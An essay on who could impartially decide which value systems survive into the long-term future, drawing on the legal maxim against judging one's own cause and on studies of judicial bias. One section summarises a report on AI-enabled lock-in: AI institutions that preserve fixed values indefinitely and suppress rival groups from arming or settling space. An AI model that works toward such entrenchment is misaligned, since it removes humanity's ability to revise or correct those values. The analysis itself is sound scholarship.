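# Can anyone judge impartially which values survive into the long-term future?

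## The rule against judging one's own cause, and why it matters for the long-term future

An exclusion decision denies a value system any share of, or influence over, the long-term future. A value system is a set of views about what is good or right that a person, a group or an AI system acts on. Governments and churches have often tried to stamp out rival creeds, and later generations have sometimes revived them. Advanced AI and the settlement of space might make some future attempt permanent. Whoever makes an exclusion decision will already hold values that the decision helps or harms, which conflicts with the old legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, no one should be judge in their own cause.

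Suppose a council must decide which groups get a share of the resources of space. Group A wants to protect individual choice everywhere. Group B wants to found communities whose members may not leave. Group C wants as many digital minds, or minds that run on computers, as possible. The council is tempted to give shares to A and C but nothing to B.

The temptation has some basis, because children born in B's settlements would never have agreed to stay there, and a council that cared about them might refuse B on that ground alone. But B's representatives will point out that the members who care most about individual choice are A's natural allies, and that C can run more minds on every star B does not get. Courts have long recognised the kind of interest C has in that gain, but it is more disputed whether A's allies have a stake merely because they dislike B's way of life.

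### The maxim in Roman and English law

The emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian sent the rule to the prefect of Rome in a decree of the 370s, and the compilers of the Justinian Code, the sixth-century collection of imperial law, kept it. In S. P. Scott's translation, *The Enactments of Justinian* (1932), no one may judge his own case "or interpret the law for himself", because it would be "very unjust" to let anyone rule on his own affairs. The decree doesn't explain further, but the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that an older Roman code seems to derive the principle from the rule that no one may testify for himself.

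English lawyers reached this rule in their own way. According to the legal historian D. E. C. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, the earliest writers on English law held that a proper judgment requires a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge who are three different people. John Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, retells a fifteenth-century example of what happens otherwise. By the custom of one manor, the lord could seize cattle that strayed onto his land and hold them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord set, even a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of trampled grass.

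The leading precedent is *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham, who had a medical doctorate from Cambridge, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors examined him, found him incompetent, fined him and, when he kept practising, had him jailed for seven days. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. One of the reasons Chief Justice Edward Coke gave was that the censors "cannot be Judges, Ministers, and parties", an objection that did not require him to show they had misjudged Bonham's competence. The censors issued the summons and passed sentence, and their College received half of the fine.

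### Hobbes's two arguments

That leaves open what is wrong with judging one's own cause if the verdict might be correct. Thomas Hobbes gave two answers in one sentence of *Leviathan* (1651). He presumed that people do everything for their own benefit, and concluded that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". This first answer is about error, since an interested judge will probably get the case wrong.

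Hobbes then supposed that the man is perfectly fit to judge. Equity still allows each party equal benefit, so if one may act as judge, the other may too, and the controversy, "that is, the cause of war", remains. This argument from equality would apply even to a judge who never made a mistake. Hobbes seems to have added it late. In the earlier *De Cive*, he argued only that a party to the dispute cannot hold the balance "so exactly as a third man would do".

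The two arguments call for different remedies. If the problem is error, anything that improves the verdict helps, such as better evidence, published reasons, a reviewer who looks for mistakes, or a judge with less to gain. As the wording of *De Cive* shows, the error argument also counts against an interested judge only if some available third person would do better. Suppose the council could prove that A's allies predict life in B's settlements as accurately as anyone alive. Most of the error argument would no longer apply, but B would be no happier and could still ask why A's allies judge B and never the other way round.

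To meet that complaint, the council needs a judge whom both sides accept or a procedure that gives both the same standing, such as a coin toss. A page earlier, Hobbes prescribed lots or alternating use for goods that people can neither divide nor enjoy in common. But a coin toss satisfies the equality argument by giving up on accuracy, so it does nothing for someone who worries that the council will make a terrible mistake about the children in B's settlements, and the council would have to know which complaint it was trying to answer.

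Hobbes based his equality argument on the need for peace rather than on people being equally wise. He thought that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, even if nature made them unequal. The weakness is that this gives a strong reason to treat B as an equal if B can fight, but a much weaker one if B is small and poor. To protect powerless groups, the argument needs a moral premise about equality that doesn't depend on the danger of war.

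### Locke's judge and Madison's legislature

John Locke used the maxim to argue for government. In the state of nature, his term for life without a common authority, everyone has the right to punish breaches of natural law. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke granted the objection that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that revenge carries them too far. He saw civil government as the remedy because it supplies three things the state of nature lacks: a settled, known law, a "known and indifferent judge", and the power to carry out the sentence.

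Two details of Locke's account matter for the council. First, he thought people were "too remiss in other men's" cases as well as too hot in their own. A judge with no stake may not take the trouble to judge well, so a panel of outsiders who do not care what happens around distant stars is not obviously better than A's allies. Second, he argued that absolute monarchs "are but men", so a people who hand every dispute to one of them have left a man as judge in his own case, with nobody at liberty to question him. Locke thought this made them worse off than in the state of nature, where a person who judges wrongly at least has to answer for it to the rest of mankind. A council with the last word on space would be more like Locke's monarch than his indifferent judge.

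The council's size would not solve this problem. In *Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison repeated the maxim about a single man and added that "with greater reason, a body of men" are unfit to be judges and parties at once. He argued that many acts of legislation are in effect judicial rulings on the rights of large groups. Landowners, manufacturers, merchants and financiers have different interests, and the legislators come from their ranks. By this reasoning, if A and C form a majority and vote B out, two of the parties have ruled on the case.

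Vermeule calls Madison's use of the maxim at least doubly metaphorical, since legislators are not judges and their interest in a law is usually indirect. The point is fair, but the council's case is more like a trial than most legislation is, because B is an identifiable party and the vote decides its claim. Madison also did not conclude that legislatures should stop ruling on such matters, and he described the regulation of clashing interests as "the principal task of modern Legislation".

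### How far the rule reaches

Madison's extension of the maxim was one of several. Vermeule orders the maxim's uses by how far they are from its core use, and each has a counterpart on the council.

| What links the judge to the case | A counterpart on the council |
|---|---|
| The judge is a named party | A's own delegate votes on A's share |
| The judge has a financial interest | A member owns a company that would build C's computers |
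| Relatives or friends have a financial interest | A member's daughter owns that company |
| The judge's institution would gain power or perks | A ruling against B would enlarge the council's own authority |
| The judge appears to have an interest | A member with no known ties dines every week with A's leaders |

The courts widened the rule over centuries. English judges were once allowed to hear cases involving their relatives. Yale recounts that Thomas More, as Lord Chancellor, heard a case in which his son-in-law was a party, and ruled against him. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the rule covers any cause in which the judge has an interest, and Orth reads the decision as covering even the appearance of an interest. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the United States Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received part of the fine on top of his salary, much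 the same arrangement as in Bonham's day. American federal law now requires judges to step aside whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality.

The law also grew stricter about groups of judges. In 1607 the King's Bench upheld a Newcastle judgment even though the plaintiff had become mayor there, because the court had given the judgment, not the mayor alone. In 1845 the Court of Queen's Bench held that one judge with an interest in the case voids the decision, even if a disinterested majority supports it. Under the modern rule, a single member with such an interest would void the council's whole verdict.

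Each broader version of the rule disqualifies more people, and the biases it adds are probably weaker on average. The broadest version would disqualify almost everyone on the council. Partly for this reason, Vermeule thinks the rule is a misleading half-truth. The common law has long let judges hear a case out of necessity when every judge would otherwise have to withdraw.

Impartiality, independence and neutrality often go together, but they are different. Impartiality means deciding without giving extra weight to one's own interests, group or position. Independence means that nobody else can tell the judge how to decide, or reward or punish the judge for the decision. Neutrality means that the decision favours none of the competing value systems. Council members with lifetime appointments would be independent but could still be partial to A. An impartial council might hear everyone fairly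 and then exclude B, which would not be a neutral outcome.

### Why a permanent decision is harder than a lawsuit

Bonham could take his case to the Court of Common Pleas, which received no share of the College's fines and could overrule its censors. He was also still alive to benefit when it did. An exclusion decision might come with none of these advantages.

Appeal is the easiest safeguard to lose. A higher court can ordinarily set aside an interested judge's verdict, but there is no appeal from the highest authority. As Orth explains, the jurist William Blackstone conceded in the eighteenth century that if Parliament plainly enacted that a man should try his own causes, no English court could stop it. Disinterested outsiders would also be scarce. When two farmers sue each other over a field, almost everyone else is indifferent to who wins, but very few people are indifferent to which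 values govern the rest of history, and those who are may be the negligent judges Locke warned about.

A decision about the long-term future also can't be made a second time. Locke allowed a person to kill a violent robber, even though the courts could have punished the robbery later, because a lost life "is capable of no reparation" and the attacker leaves no time to appeal to a common judge. A vote on space resources is very different from a highway robbery. But a group that expects a biased verdict that is final and can't be repaired has little reason to wait for it peacefully, and its best time to fight is before the vote.

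The fullest case that such a verdict could last is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so entrenched that they last for an extremely long time. Under the report's test, lock-in of values happens worldwide when powerful actors might have ended up adopting many different values before it, but all hold values from a much smaller set after it. Excluding B would be a step in that direction, and would meet the test if A's and C's values were the only ones left among the powerful. The report makes three claims, all of which assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

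1. People could preserve highly detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information. Digital error correction would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents. The record could even be a mind, human or artificial, that later officials consult about cases nobody foresaw.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those values faithfully until something external stopped them or the values themselves told them to stop. To prevent drift, such an institution could restart an unaltered copy of an early system for each hard decision, or put the question to many slightly different copies and take the majority view.
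3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The third claim is the most relevant to B. A dominant institution could watch potential rivals with few resources and stop them from arming or from leaving to settle empty regions of space, so B could not go elsewhere and start again. *AGI and Lock-in* finds only three limits on such an institution: alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical disruption on the scale of the universe.

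These claims concern what is feasible; the report leaves open how likely anyone is to do it. The second claim also depends on solving the alignment problem, that of controlling what AI systems aim at, which the report treats as unsolved but probably soluble with enough time and effort. The report also allows that institutions that keep doing moral philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, excluding B would matter less in the long run, because A's heirs might come to accept whatever was right in B's view, or B's heirs would have dropped that view anyway. The council would be rash to count on this, since an institution can also protect its founding values by forbidding reflection that might change them.

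Permanence is partly a design choice, however. An institution could be designed so that only certain people could change it later, so the council could exclude B now and give someone the power to reopen the case. But if B has no territory and, after a few generations, no members, the people holding that power will be the heirs of A and C.

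## Does holding a value give a judge a stake?

B could object to more people than the heirs of A and C. Its advocates might say that nobody at all is fit to decide whether B has a place in the future, and give this argument:

1. Anyone competent to make an exclusion decision holds values.
2. The decision will help or harm those values.
3. A judge whose values a decision helps or harms has a stake in it.
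4. A judge with a stake may not decide.

The first three premises imply that every possible authority has a stake, and together with the fourth they imply that none may act. The argument is about stakes in values, which judges have when a decision helps or harms values they hold. Judges have a material stake when they could gain or lose money, power or resources. American judges withdraw over money and family ties but rarely over their opinions, so premises 3 and 4 look like the weak points.

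### Could a judge have no preference?

A competent judge almost certainly holds values. In *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal*, the legal scholar Brian Flanagan (2007) argues that bills of rights are so vague that judges have to make some law to apply them, and that nobody can make law without ideas about what is morally and politically desirable. He adds that courts can't be equally likely to favour either side unless they decide at random. The council would have even less text to guide it than a constitutional court has.

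The decision will usually, but not always, help or harm the judge's values. Suppose that two religious communities, D and E, disagree only about the dates of their feasts, and the council has room for only one of them around a certain star. A council member from A who has never thought about feast days has many values, but neither outcome would help or harm those values. So a judge could be indifferent between two particular value systems. She wouldn't have to stay indifferent, since the purpose of a hearing is to let her form a view.

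But she would have to be indifferent to everything that comes with the result. If D's delegates usually vote with A, or A would receive the star if neither community qualified, she has a reason to care that is unrelated to feasts. She may also be indifferent only because she knows very little about either side, in which case Locke's worry about remiss judges applies to her.

B is unlikely to find such a judge, because people who try to exclude a value system forever usually object to something they find abhorrent, rather than to its feast days. The council couldn't solve the problem by finding a different indifferent judge for each pair of value systems either. Ten value systems make 45 pairs, and the separate verdicts might not produce a consistent ranking. For example, one judge could rank D above E, another E above F, and a third F above D.

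### Money, kinship and opinions in court

William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote a well-known defence of judges with opinions. While working at the Justice Department, he had commented publicly on how the law applied to *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a constitutional challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. He then joined the Supreme Court and cast the crucial fifth vote for the Army. The challengers asked him to disqualify himself, and he explained his refusal in a memorandum, which is available on Justia.

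Rehnquist's main evidence was what earlier justices had done. As a senator, Hugo Black had been a principal author of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and he later sat in the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter had co-written a book attacking court injunctions against unions and helped draft the act that restricted such injunctions, then wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on the act's scope. According to a summary by the lawyer John P. Frank, which Rehnquist quoted, justices stepped aside if they had a "dollar interest", if they were related to a party or to counsel, or if they or their old law office had dealt with the matter, and "otherwise, generally no".

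Rehnquist also argued that because most justices reach the Court in middle age, a new justice whose mind was blank on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". He thought it was largely a matter of luck whether a justice's opinions had become public, so their being public was a poor reason to disqualify anyone.

These are good arguments about general opinions, but Rehnquist had gone further by commenting on a pending case. Congress rewrote the disqualification statute in 1974, partly because of his decision to sit, according to *Actors in the Judicial Process*. Flanagan recounts that Rehnquist later told senators there would probably have been "a very strong ground" for disqualifying him under the new law, though he was not dissatisfied with his conduct under the old one.

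Under the new statute, not every strong opinion counted as a bias. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Liteky v. United States* (1994) concerned protesters who had spilled human blood on walls and objects at Fort Benning, a military base. The trial judge had convicted one of them, a Catholic priest, after an earlier protest there, and the defendants said the judge had shown hostility towards their beliefs. The lower court held that nothing a judge does during judicial proceedings is grounds for disqualification. This was a strict version of the "extrajudicial source" rule, under which a bias counts only if it comes from outside the proceedings.

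Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated the source of a judge's opinion as important but not decisive. A judge who first learns of an obscure religious sect during a long trial and comes to hate all its followers is biased, even though the hatred began in court. Forming a view of the law through scholarly reading doesn't make a judge biased, even though the reading happens outside court. Opinions that come from the evidence disqualify a judge only when they are so extreme that fair judgment becomes impossible. The protesters lost, and four justices agreed with that result but thought Scalia gave too much weight to where an opinion came from. They would have asked whether a fair-minded person could set the hostility aside.

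The sect example could easily be about B. Under either test, council members may end the hearing with a low opinion of B's way of life, as long as they don't hate its followers too much to judge them fairly.

Scalia drew further distinctions in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), where he considered three possible meanings of "impartiality". Minnesota elects its judges, but it forbade candidates to announce their views on disputed legal or political issues. The state said the ban protected impartiality, and Scalia complained that nobody had defined the word.

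| Meaning of impartiality | What it gives a party | Scalia's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No bias for or against either party | The judge applies the law to this party as to any other | The traditional meaning, but the ban barely served it, since it covered views on issues and not on parties |
| No preconceptions about the law | An equal chance to persuade the judge | Virtually impossible to find, and hardly desirable |
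| Open-mindedness | At least some chance to persuade the judge | Perhaps desirable, but not the reason for the ban |

The Court struck the ban down. On the traditional meaning, a judge who rejects a legal position is not biased against the party that relies on it, because "Any party taking that position is just as likely to lose." This works in ordinary lawsuits because a party isn't tied to one position. A landlord can argue for one reading of a statute this year and against it the next. But B is defined by its position, and it may be the only claimant that forbids its members to leave. A council that always rejects that position will always reject B, so it will be hard to say whether the council is against B or only against B's position. One of the main legal reasons for not counting opinions as bias is therefore much weaker in an exclusion decision.

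### When has a judge prejudged the case?

Flanagan draws the line in a different place. In March 2006, Scalia spoke at the University of Freiburg in Switzerland, less than three weeks before the Supreme Court heard *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a case about whether a military commission could try a Guantanamo Bay detainee. Scalia told the audience that giving a man captured in war a full jury trial was "crazy", and mentioned having had a son on the battlefield. A group of retired generals asked him to withdraw from the case, but he stayed on it and dissented when the Court ruled for Hamdan.

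Flanagan, who had helped prepare a brief supporting Hamdan, accepts that judges may hold and announce general views about morality and the constitution. He objects to judges settling in advance how those views apply to a pending case. Litigants choose which facts to present based on a theory of why they matter. For example, a defendant mentions that the police tortured him into confessing because he thinks the law excludes such confessions. A judge who has settled the legal question without hearing that theory cannot properly assess the facts either.

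By this test, A's allies could believe that everyone should be free to leave any community and still judge B, as long as they had not worked out beforehand what this belief meant for B. They would have to listen, for example, to B's reasons for thinking parents may commit their children to the settlement. But some general views settle a case almost by themselves. People who think no community may ever hold its members against their will have more or less decided B's case, even if they have never heard of B.

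Flanagan also denies that holding an opinion is like having a financial stake. Judges need moral views to decide hard constitutional cases, but they can easily decide them without a financial interest in the result. He thinks a judge with money at stake is still a judge in his own case, however open-minded he is. This is probably the best reason to reject premise 3 as a rule for courts.

### Reasons to count values as stakes here

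Hobbes would have disqualified more judges than modern courts do. In a passage of *Leviathan* that Vermeule quotes, he rejected any arbitrator who would get more "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory than from the other's. He called this "an unavoidable bribe". Pleasure seems to include the satisfaction A's allies would take in seeing B fail.

Modern law partly agrees with him. The federal statute disqualifies judges if they know that the result could substantially affect the interests of a close relative, such as a niece, even if the judges themselves would not gain financially. A likely reason is that people identify with their relatives and want them to do well. Many people identify at least as strongly with a religion or a way of life, and some have died for one. If identifying with a relative is a reason to distrust a judge, identifying with a religion or a way of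 life seems relevant too.

However, holding a value can differ from being related to one of the parties. Someone may hold a value because she thinks it is correct, and give it up if she hears a good enough argument against it, but nobody stops caring about a niece because the other party's niece is more deserving. How much of a stake a value gives a judge therefore depends largely on how she holds it. A council member who would want A's values to prevail even if they turned out to be mistaken has a stake very similar to a relative's.

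The lack of a shared law is another reason. Flanagan points out that litigants recognise a legal system's account of authority when they sue on its terms, so they can't call a judge partial for citing his own earlier dissent. B has not agreed to anything comparable. If A and B accept no common constitution for distant stars, the council has to use its own values both to set the standard and to apply it. Constitutional judges sometimes come close to doing this, but they start from a text that binds both sides.

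Courts can also reverse their own decisions. In 2003 the Supreme Court overruled a decision from 17 years earlier and adopted the analysis of a justice who had dissented from it. Someone who loses because of the judges' convictions can therefore hope for different judges, but a permanent exclusion would remove that hope. Permanence gives a judge with firm convictions more to win or lose, though it does not turn an opinion into a stake.

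### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may say that talk of stakes is confused. If it is wrong to hold people in a community they want to leave, then a judge who rules against B on that ground is right, not biased. In the same way, nobody accuses an examiner of having a stake in arithmetic for marking a sum wrong.

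The majority in *Liteky* made a similar point about ordinary language. One would not say that world opinion is biased against Adolf Hitler, Scalia wrote, because "biased" implies a disposition that is "somehow wrongful or inappropriate". He also wrote that a juror who always votes for the insurance company is partial, but one who always votes for whichever party the contract supports is not.

The realist is right that a moral conviction is not a bias merely because it favours one side. Few people would disqualify every opponent of slavery from judging a society of slaveholders. But this reply is much less useful for choosing a judge, because B's members can be realists too and can defend a judge of their own in the same way. The jurors can look up the contract, but A and B have no text that both accept as a statement of the moral truth. Realists also have a particular reason to worry about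 distorted judgment, because they think there is a correct answer that the council might miss.

Besides, people with the right values can still get the facts wrong. Scalia's examples of bias include a juror so inflamed by properly admitted evidence that he will vote guilty regardless of the facts. A's allies might be right that people should be free to leave, yet greatly overestimate how many of B's children would want to. The reply also doesn't answer Hobbes's argument from equality, which doesn't depend on the judge being wrong.

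Premise 3 is therefore too broad. A judge gains a stake by wanting a value to win whether or not it is correct, not merely by holding it. It is difficult for other people, and perhaps for the judge, to tell the two apart.

### The stakes of developers, states and coalitions

Even a real stake does not always disqualify a judge. In her own opinion in *White*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that elected judges are likely to feel "at least some personal stake in the outcome of every publicized case", yet 39 American states then held some form of judicial election.

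Courts look at the kind of stake and its size. Esenberg writes in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* that constitutional due process long required judges to withdraw only if they had a financial interest or were in some sense also acting as prosecutor. The Supreme Court went further in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A company's chief executive had spent a large sum supporting a judge's election campaign, and the Court held 5–4 that the judge's possible debt of gratitude required him to withdraw from the company's case. The majority repeatedly described the facts as rare or extreme.

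Flanagan's contrast between money and opinions suggests a more workable version of premise 4, which is that a judge may not decide while holding a stake the job does not require. A council member could sell her shares in the company that builds C's computers, but she could not judge B without some view of how people should live.

The authorities that might one day make an exclusion decision differ a lot in these respects. An AI developer that chooses its models' values has both kinds of stake. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to think and behave, describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success" and that success as central to the company's mission. It is good that Anthropic admits this, but the link between success and mission makes the two stakes hard to separate. By the company's own account, a choice of values that drove customers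 away would also set back the mission.

Writing such a document is not an exclusion decision, since Anthropic intends to keep revising it. Who should have a say in the revisions is still unsettled. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a forum post, suggests that the company promise to consult both its employee Amanda Askell and the latest version of Claude Opus about any change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. That would make the process more transparent, but it would not involve anyone outside the company.

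A state racing a rival for military or economic advantage probably has a larger material stake than any company. It might gain from excluding the rival's values even if its leaders had no objection to them, because this would weaken the rival. Its officials can't sell this interest as they could sell shares. If they also expect the rival to exclude them when it gets the chance, they will see tolerance as a threat to their survival.

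A coalition can dilute interests of this kind. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and managing their risks. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands among the signatories, as well as developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The declaration does not make them judges of anyone's values, but if a similar group took on that job, any French interest in promoting Mistral would compete with any Canadian interest in promoting Cohere.

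Interests that all the members share would not cancel out. The declaration begins with the signatories' "shared interest" in AI that is safe, useful and widely available, and describes the technology as a driver of progress "for our nations". The developers among them also sell the models that the framework would evaluate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. For now this matters little, because the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. But if the signatories had real power, they might do little to resist a rule that burdened only countries and companies outside the group. B would face the same problem if a coalition of A and C were the judge. A and C could stop each other from grabbing particular stars and still agree that B should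 have none.

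## Do judges favour their own side? The evidence

B distrusts A and C because B expects that judges tend to rule for their own side. Researchers have tested this prediction in real courts, mostly by checking whether judges treat members of their own group better than outsiders, which is called in-group bias. Their estimates of this bias range from very large among Israeli judges during a violent conflict to almost zero in India.

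### Why random assignment helps

If Muslim judges acquit Muslim defendants more often than other judges do, the reason could be favouritism, but it could also be that they hear different cases. Muslim judges may work mostly in regions with many Muslims, where people commit different crimes, or they may choose to sit in less serious cases. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) gives both as reasons not to trust a simple comparison. If cases are assigned almost at random, every kind of judge gets the same mix of defendants on average, so a systematic difference in the verdicts has to come from the judges.

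Researchers then compare how much more often each set of judges acquits defendants from group A than from group B. Suppose judges from A acquit 60% of defendants from A and 50% of defendants from B, while judges from B acquit 55% of each. The gap is 10 points for A's judges and zero for B's, so the estimated in-group bias is 10 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effect of general leniency, which would raise a judge's acquittals for both groups. It also removes the effect of any real difference in guilt between the groups, since that would affect both sets of judges equally.

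The method doesn't show which judges are biased. Defendants from A may deserve ten more acquittals in every hundred, in which case the judges from B are at fault. It also detects no bias if both sets of judges are equally unfair to B. And members of a group have more in common than their identity, as Ash and colleagues point out. If female defendants more often have children, and female judges are more lenient to parents, the result will look like favouritism towards women.

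### Ethnicity and nationality

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Israeli small claims courts, where chance effectively decided whether a case went to an Arab or a Jewish judge. Shayo and Zussman (2011), in *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, found that between 2000 and 2004 judges favoured their own ethnic group, despite a strong norm against discrimination. The bias was strongly associated with the amount of terrorism near the court in the year before the ruling. Ash and colleagues describe their largest estimate of religious bias, about two percentage points, as an order of magnitude smaller than the Israeli one, which would put the Israeli figure at around 20 points.

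Shayo and Zussman's follow-up, *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (2017), found no general decline in the bias in 2007–2010, when there was less violence. The bias was still larger in places that had seen more violence, though the judges' personal exposure to violence did not seem to explain this. The Israeli studies are hard to generalise from, mainly because few judges work in the middle of a violent conflict between their own group and the group of the person in front of them. But a council that met soon after a war with B would be in much the same position.

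The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has a more obvious problem because some of its judges hear cases involving their own states. Ma and Guo explain in *Are ICJ judges biased?* (2018) that the fifteen permanent judges must each come from a different state, and a state with no national among them may appoint an extra judge for its own case. The court's statute requires both kinds of judge to be impartial.

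Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, examined the court's cases from 1946 to 2004. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. They found weaker evidence that judges favour states with a similar political system, and weaker evidence still for shared language and religion. Regional and military alignments seemed to have little or no influence. Votes from 2005 to 2016 again show judges favouring their home or appointing states, and states with the same majority language.

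The judges were not randomly assigned, although all the judges in a case hear the same arguments. The bigger difficulty is that a state choosing a judge, like a party appointing an arbitrator, will look for a lawyer who already agrees with it. That judge may vote for the state out of conviction, and would have done so whoever made the appointment. The preference for similarly wealthy states may also reflect conviction, since lawyers from rich countries may share views about, say, the rights of foreign investors. If the judges were simply serving their governments' interests, we would expect military allies to have done better than they did. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the judges' outlook rather than from loyalty.

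*Impartiality US Influence In International Trade Courts*, a paper about the World Trade Organization's appeal judges, calls the evidence on international courts mixed. Still, the evidence that judges favour the state that appointed them seems strong enough that B should worry about a council whose members A and C chose.

### Ideology

A's allies on the council share A's values but may not share its ethnicity or nationality, so the closest match among the court studies is *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate* (Epstein, Parker and Segal, 2018), which analyses every vote that US Supreme Court justices cast in free-expression cases from the 1953 to the 2014 terms. Liberal justices supported free-speech claims more often overall, but both liberals and conservatives were more supportive when the speaker came from their own side.

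In a 2014 summary of the project, Epstein and colleagues called the justices "opportunistic supporters" of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They expected conservative justices, for instance, to have more sympathy for an anti-abortion campaigner complaining about limits on protests. Scalia defended judges with opinions by arguing that any party taking a position the judge rejects is equally likely to lose. By that argument, a justice with a settled view of free speech should apply it to speakers of every kind, but on this evidence many justices did not.

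The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of votes. An earlier version covered 4,519 votes in 516 cases, according to Techdirt's *Judicial Problem*, so there were about nine votes per case, all on the same facts. The Court also picks its own cases, and no two of them differ only in the speaker's politics. Someone also has to decide which speakers count as liberal. Pettys criticised the 2014 version's coding and method in the *Buffalo Law Review*, and the law professor Shapiro, replying in the same journal, agreed that readers should treat its conclusions with some scepticism.

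Many other American studies compare judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents, and tend to find that the two groups rule differently. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue that these studies prove much less than they seem to, for two reasons.

One problem with using court records as evidence is that people rarely litigate when the result is obvious. If judges of all political views would agree on 99.99% of possible disputes, and the parties know it, then almost all the cases that reach court will come from the remaining 0.01%. Judges would look deeply divided even though they hardly ever disagree. Court records can also hide a bias that all the judges share, because parties who know about it will drop the cases it would make them lose.

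The other reason is that researchers usually label a ruling by who won. A ruling for the government in a criminal case counts as conservative, and one for a union counts as liberal. But judges applying broad legal terms such as "restraint of trade" have to decide what the law is for. Justice William Douglas thought American antitrust law should keep economic power dispersed, and Judge Robert Bork thought it should serve consumers. Both were ordinary legal positions that also fitted the judges' politics. The same problem affects comparisons of how harshly the two parties' appointees sentence criminals. Where the law allows a range of sentences, a difference in the averages shows that the appointees disagree about punishment, but not that either group favours its own side. Showing favouritism would require knowing whether the difference depends on who the defendant is.

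Kahan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed the identity of a party and kept everything else the same. Each participant decided two invented cases. In the first, people had left 400 large refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and the question was whether this counted as leaving "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants cross the border illegally, and the other half that they were building a fence to keep migrants out. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, which offered abortion services in one version and counselled women against abortion in the other.

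The researchers also asked participants about their values, including whether they thought the push for equal rights had gone too far. The answers let the researchers estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook.

| Group | Participants | Average effect of a congenial verdict, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | 22 (± 6) |
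| Law students | 284 | 12 (± 14) |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 (± 14) |
| Judges | 253 | −5 (± 12) |

Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found against the migrants' helpers, but only 41% found against the fence builders. Judges with the same values showed no such reversal. Most judges of every outlook thought the containers were not debris.

But the same judges split along cultural lines, as the public did, when the researchers asked how dangerous climate change and legal marijuana were. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training teaches people to notice which features of a case matter, and that this protects them from bias only while they are doing legal reasoning.

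The result is encouraging but not very precise. It fits an effect of zero about twenty times better than an effect of 10 points, but only about three times better than an effect of 5 points. The judges all sat in state courts and volunteered for the study at conferences or online lectures, and nothing depended on their answers. A real case about a border fence, with protesters outside the court, could well be harder to judge coolly.

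### How typical are the large effects?

India has deep divisions of religion, caste and gender, so if in-group bias were a general feature of judging, it should be easy to find there. Ash and colleagues collected more than five million criminal cases from trial courts across the country, dating from 2010 to 2018. The records did not give anyone's religion or gender, so the researchers trained a program to infer both from names, with about 97% accuracy. The police station and the charge determine which courtroom a case goes to, and judges rotate between courtrooms, so neither side can easily choose its judge. The researchers checked this and found that female defendants were no more likely than men to get a female judge, and Muslim defendants were no more likely than non-Muslims to get a Muslim judge.

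On average, defendants who shared the judge's gender or religion were treated no detectably differently. The sample was large enough to rule out effects above 0.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. Male judges acquitted slightly fewer defendants than female judges did, but this was true for both male and female defendants.

The researchers found two exceptions in situations that might make people more conscious of their identity. During Ramadan, a shared religion seemed to raise the chance of acquittal by about two points, though the result was only marginally significant. A shared surname, a rough sign of a shared caste, had no effect overall but raised the chance by about three points when the name was rare. In the journal version, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) still report the effect for rare names, but their abstract does not mention Ramadan and describes the effects of religion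 and gender as zero even where identity may be especially salient. The Ramadan result is probably best treated as tentative.

The study's main weakness, as described earlier, is that its estimate would not detect bias against Muslims if Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally harsh on them. The police could also be charging innocent Muslims before a judge is involved. Caste is hard to identify from surnames. Only 27% of the recorded outcomes were clearly good or bad for the defendant, although the result was the same among those.

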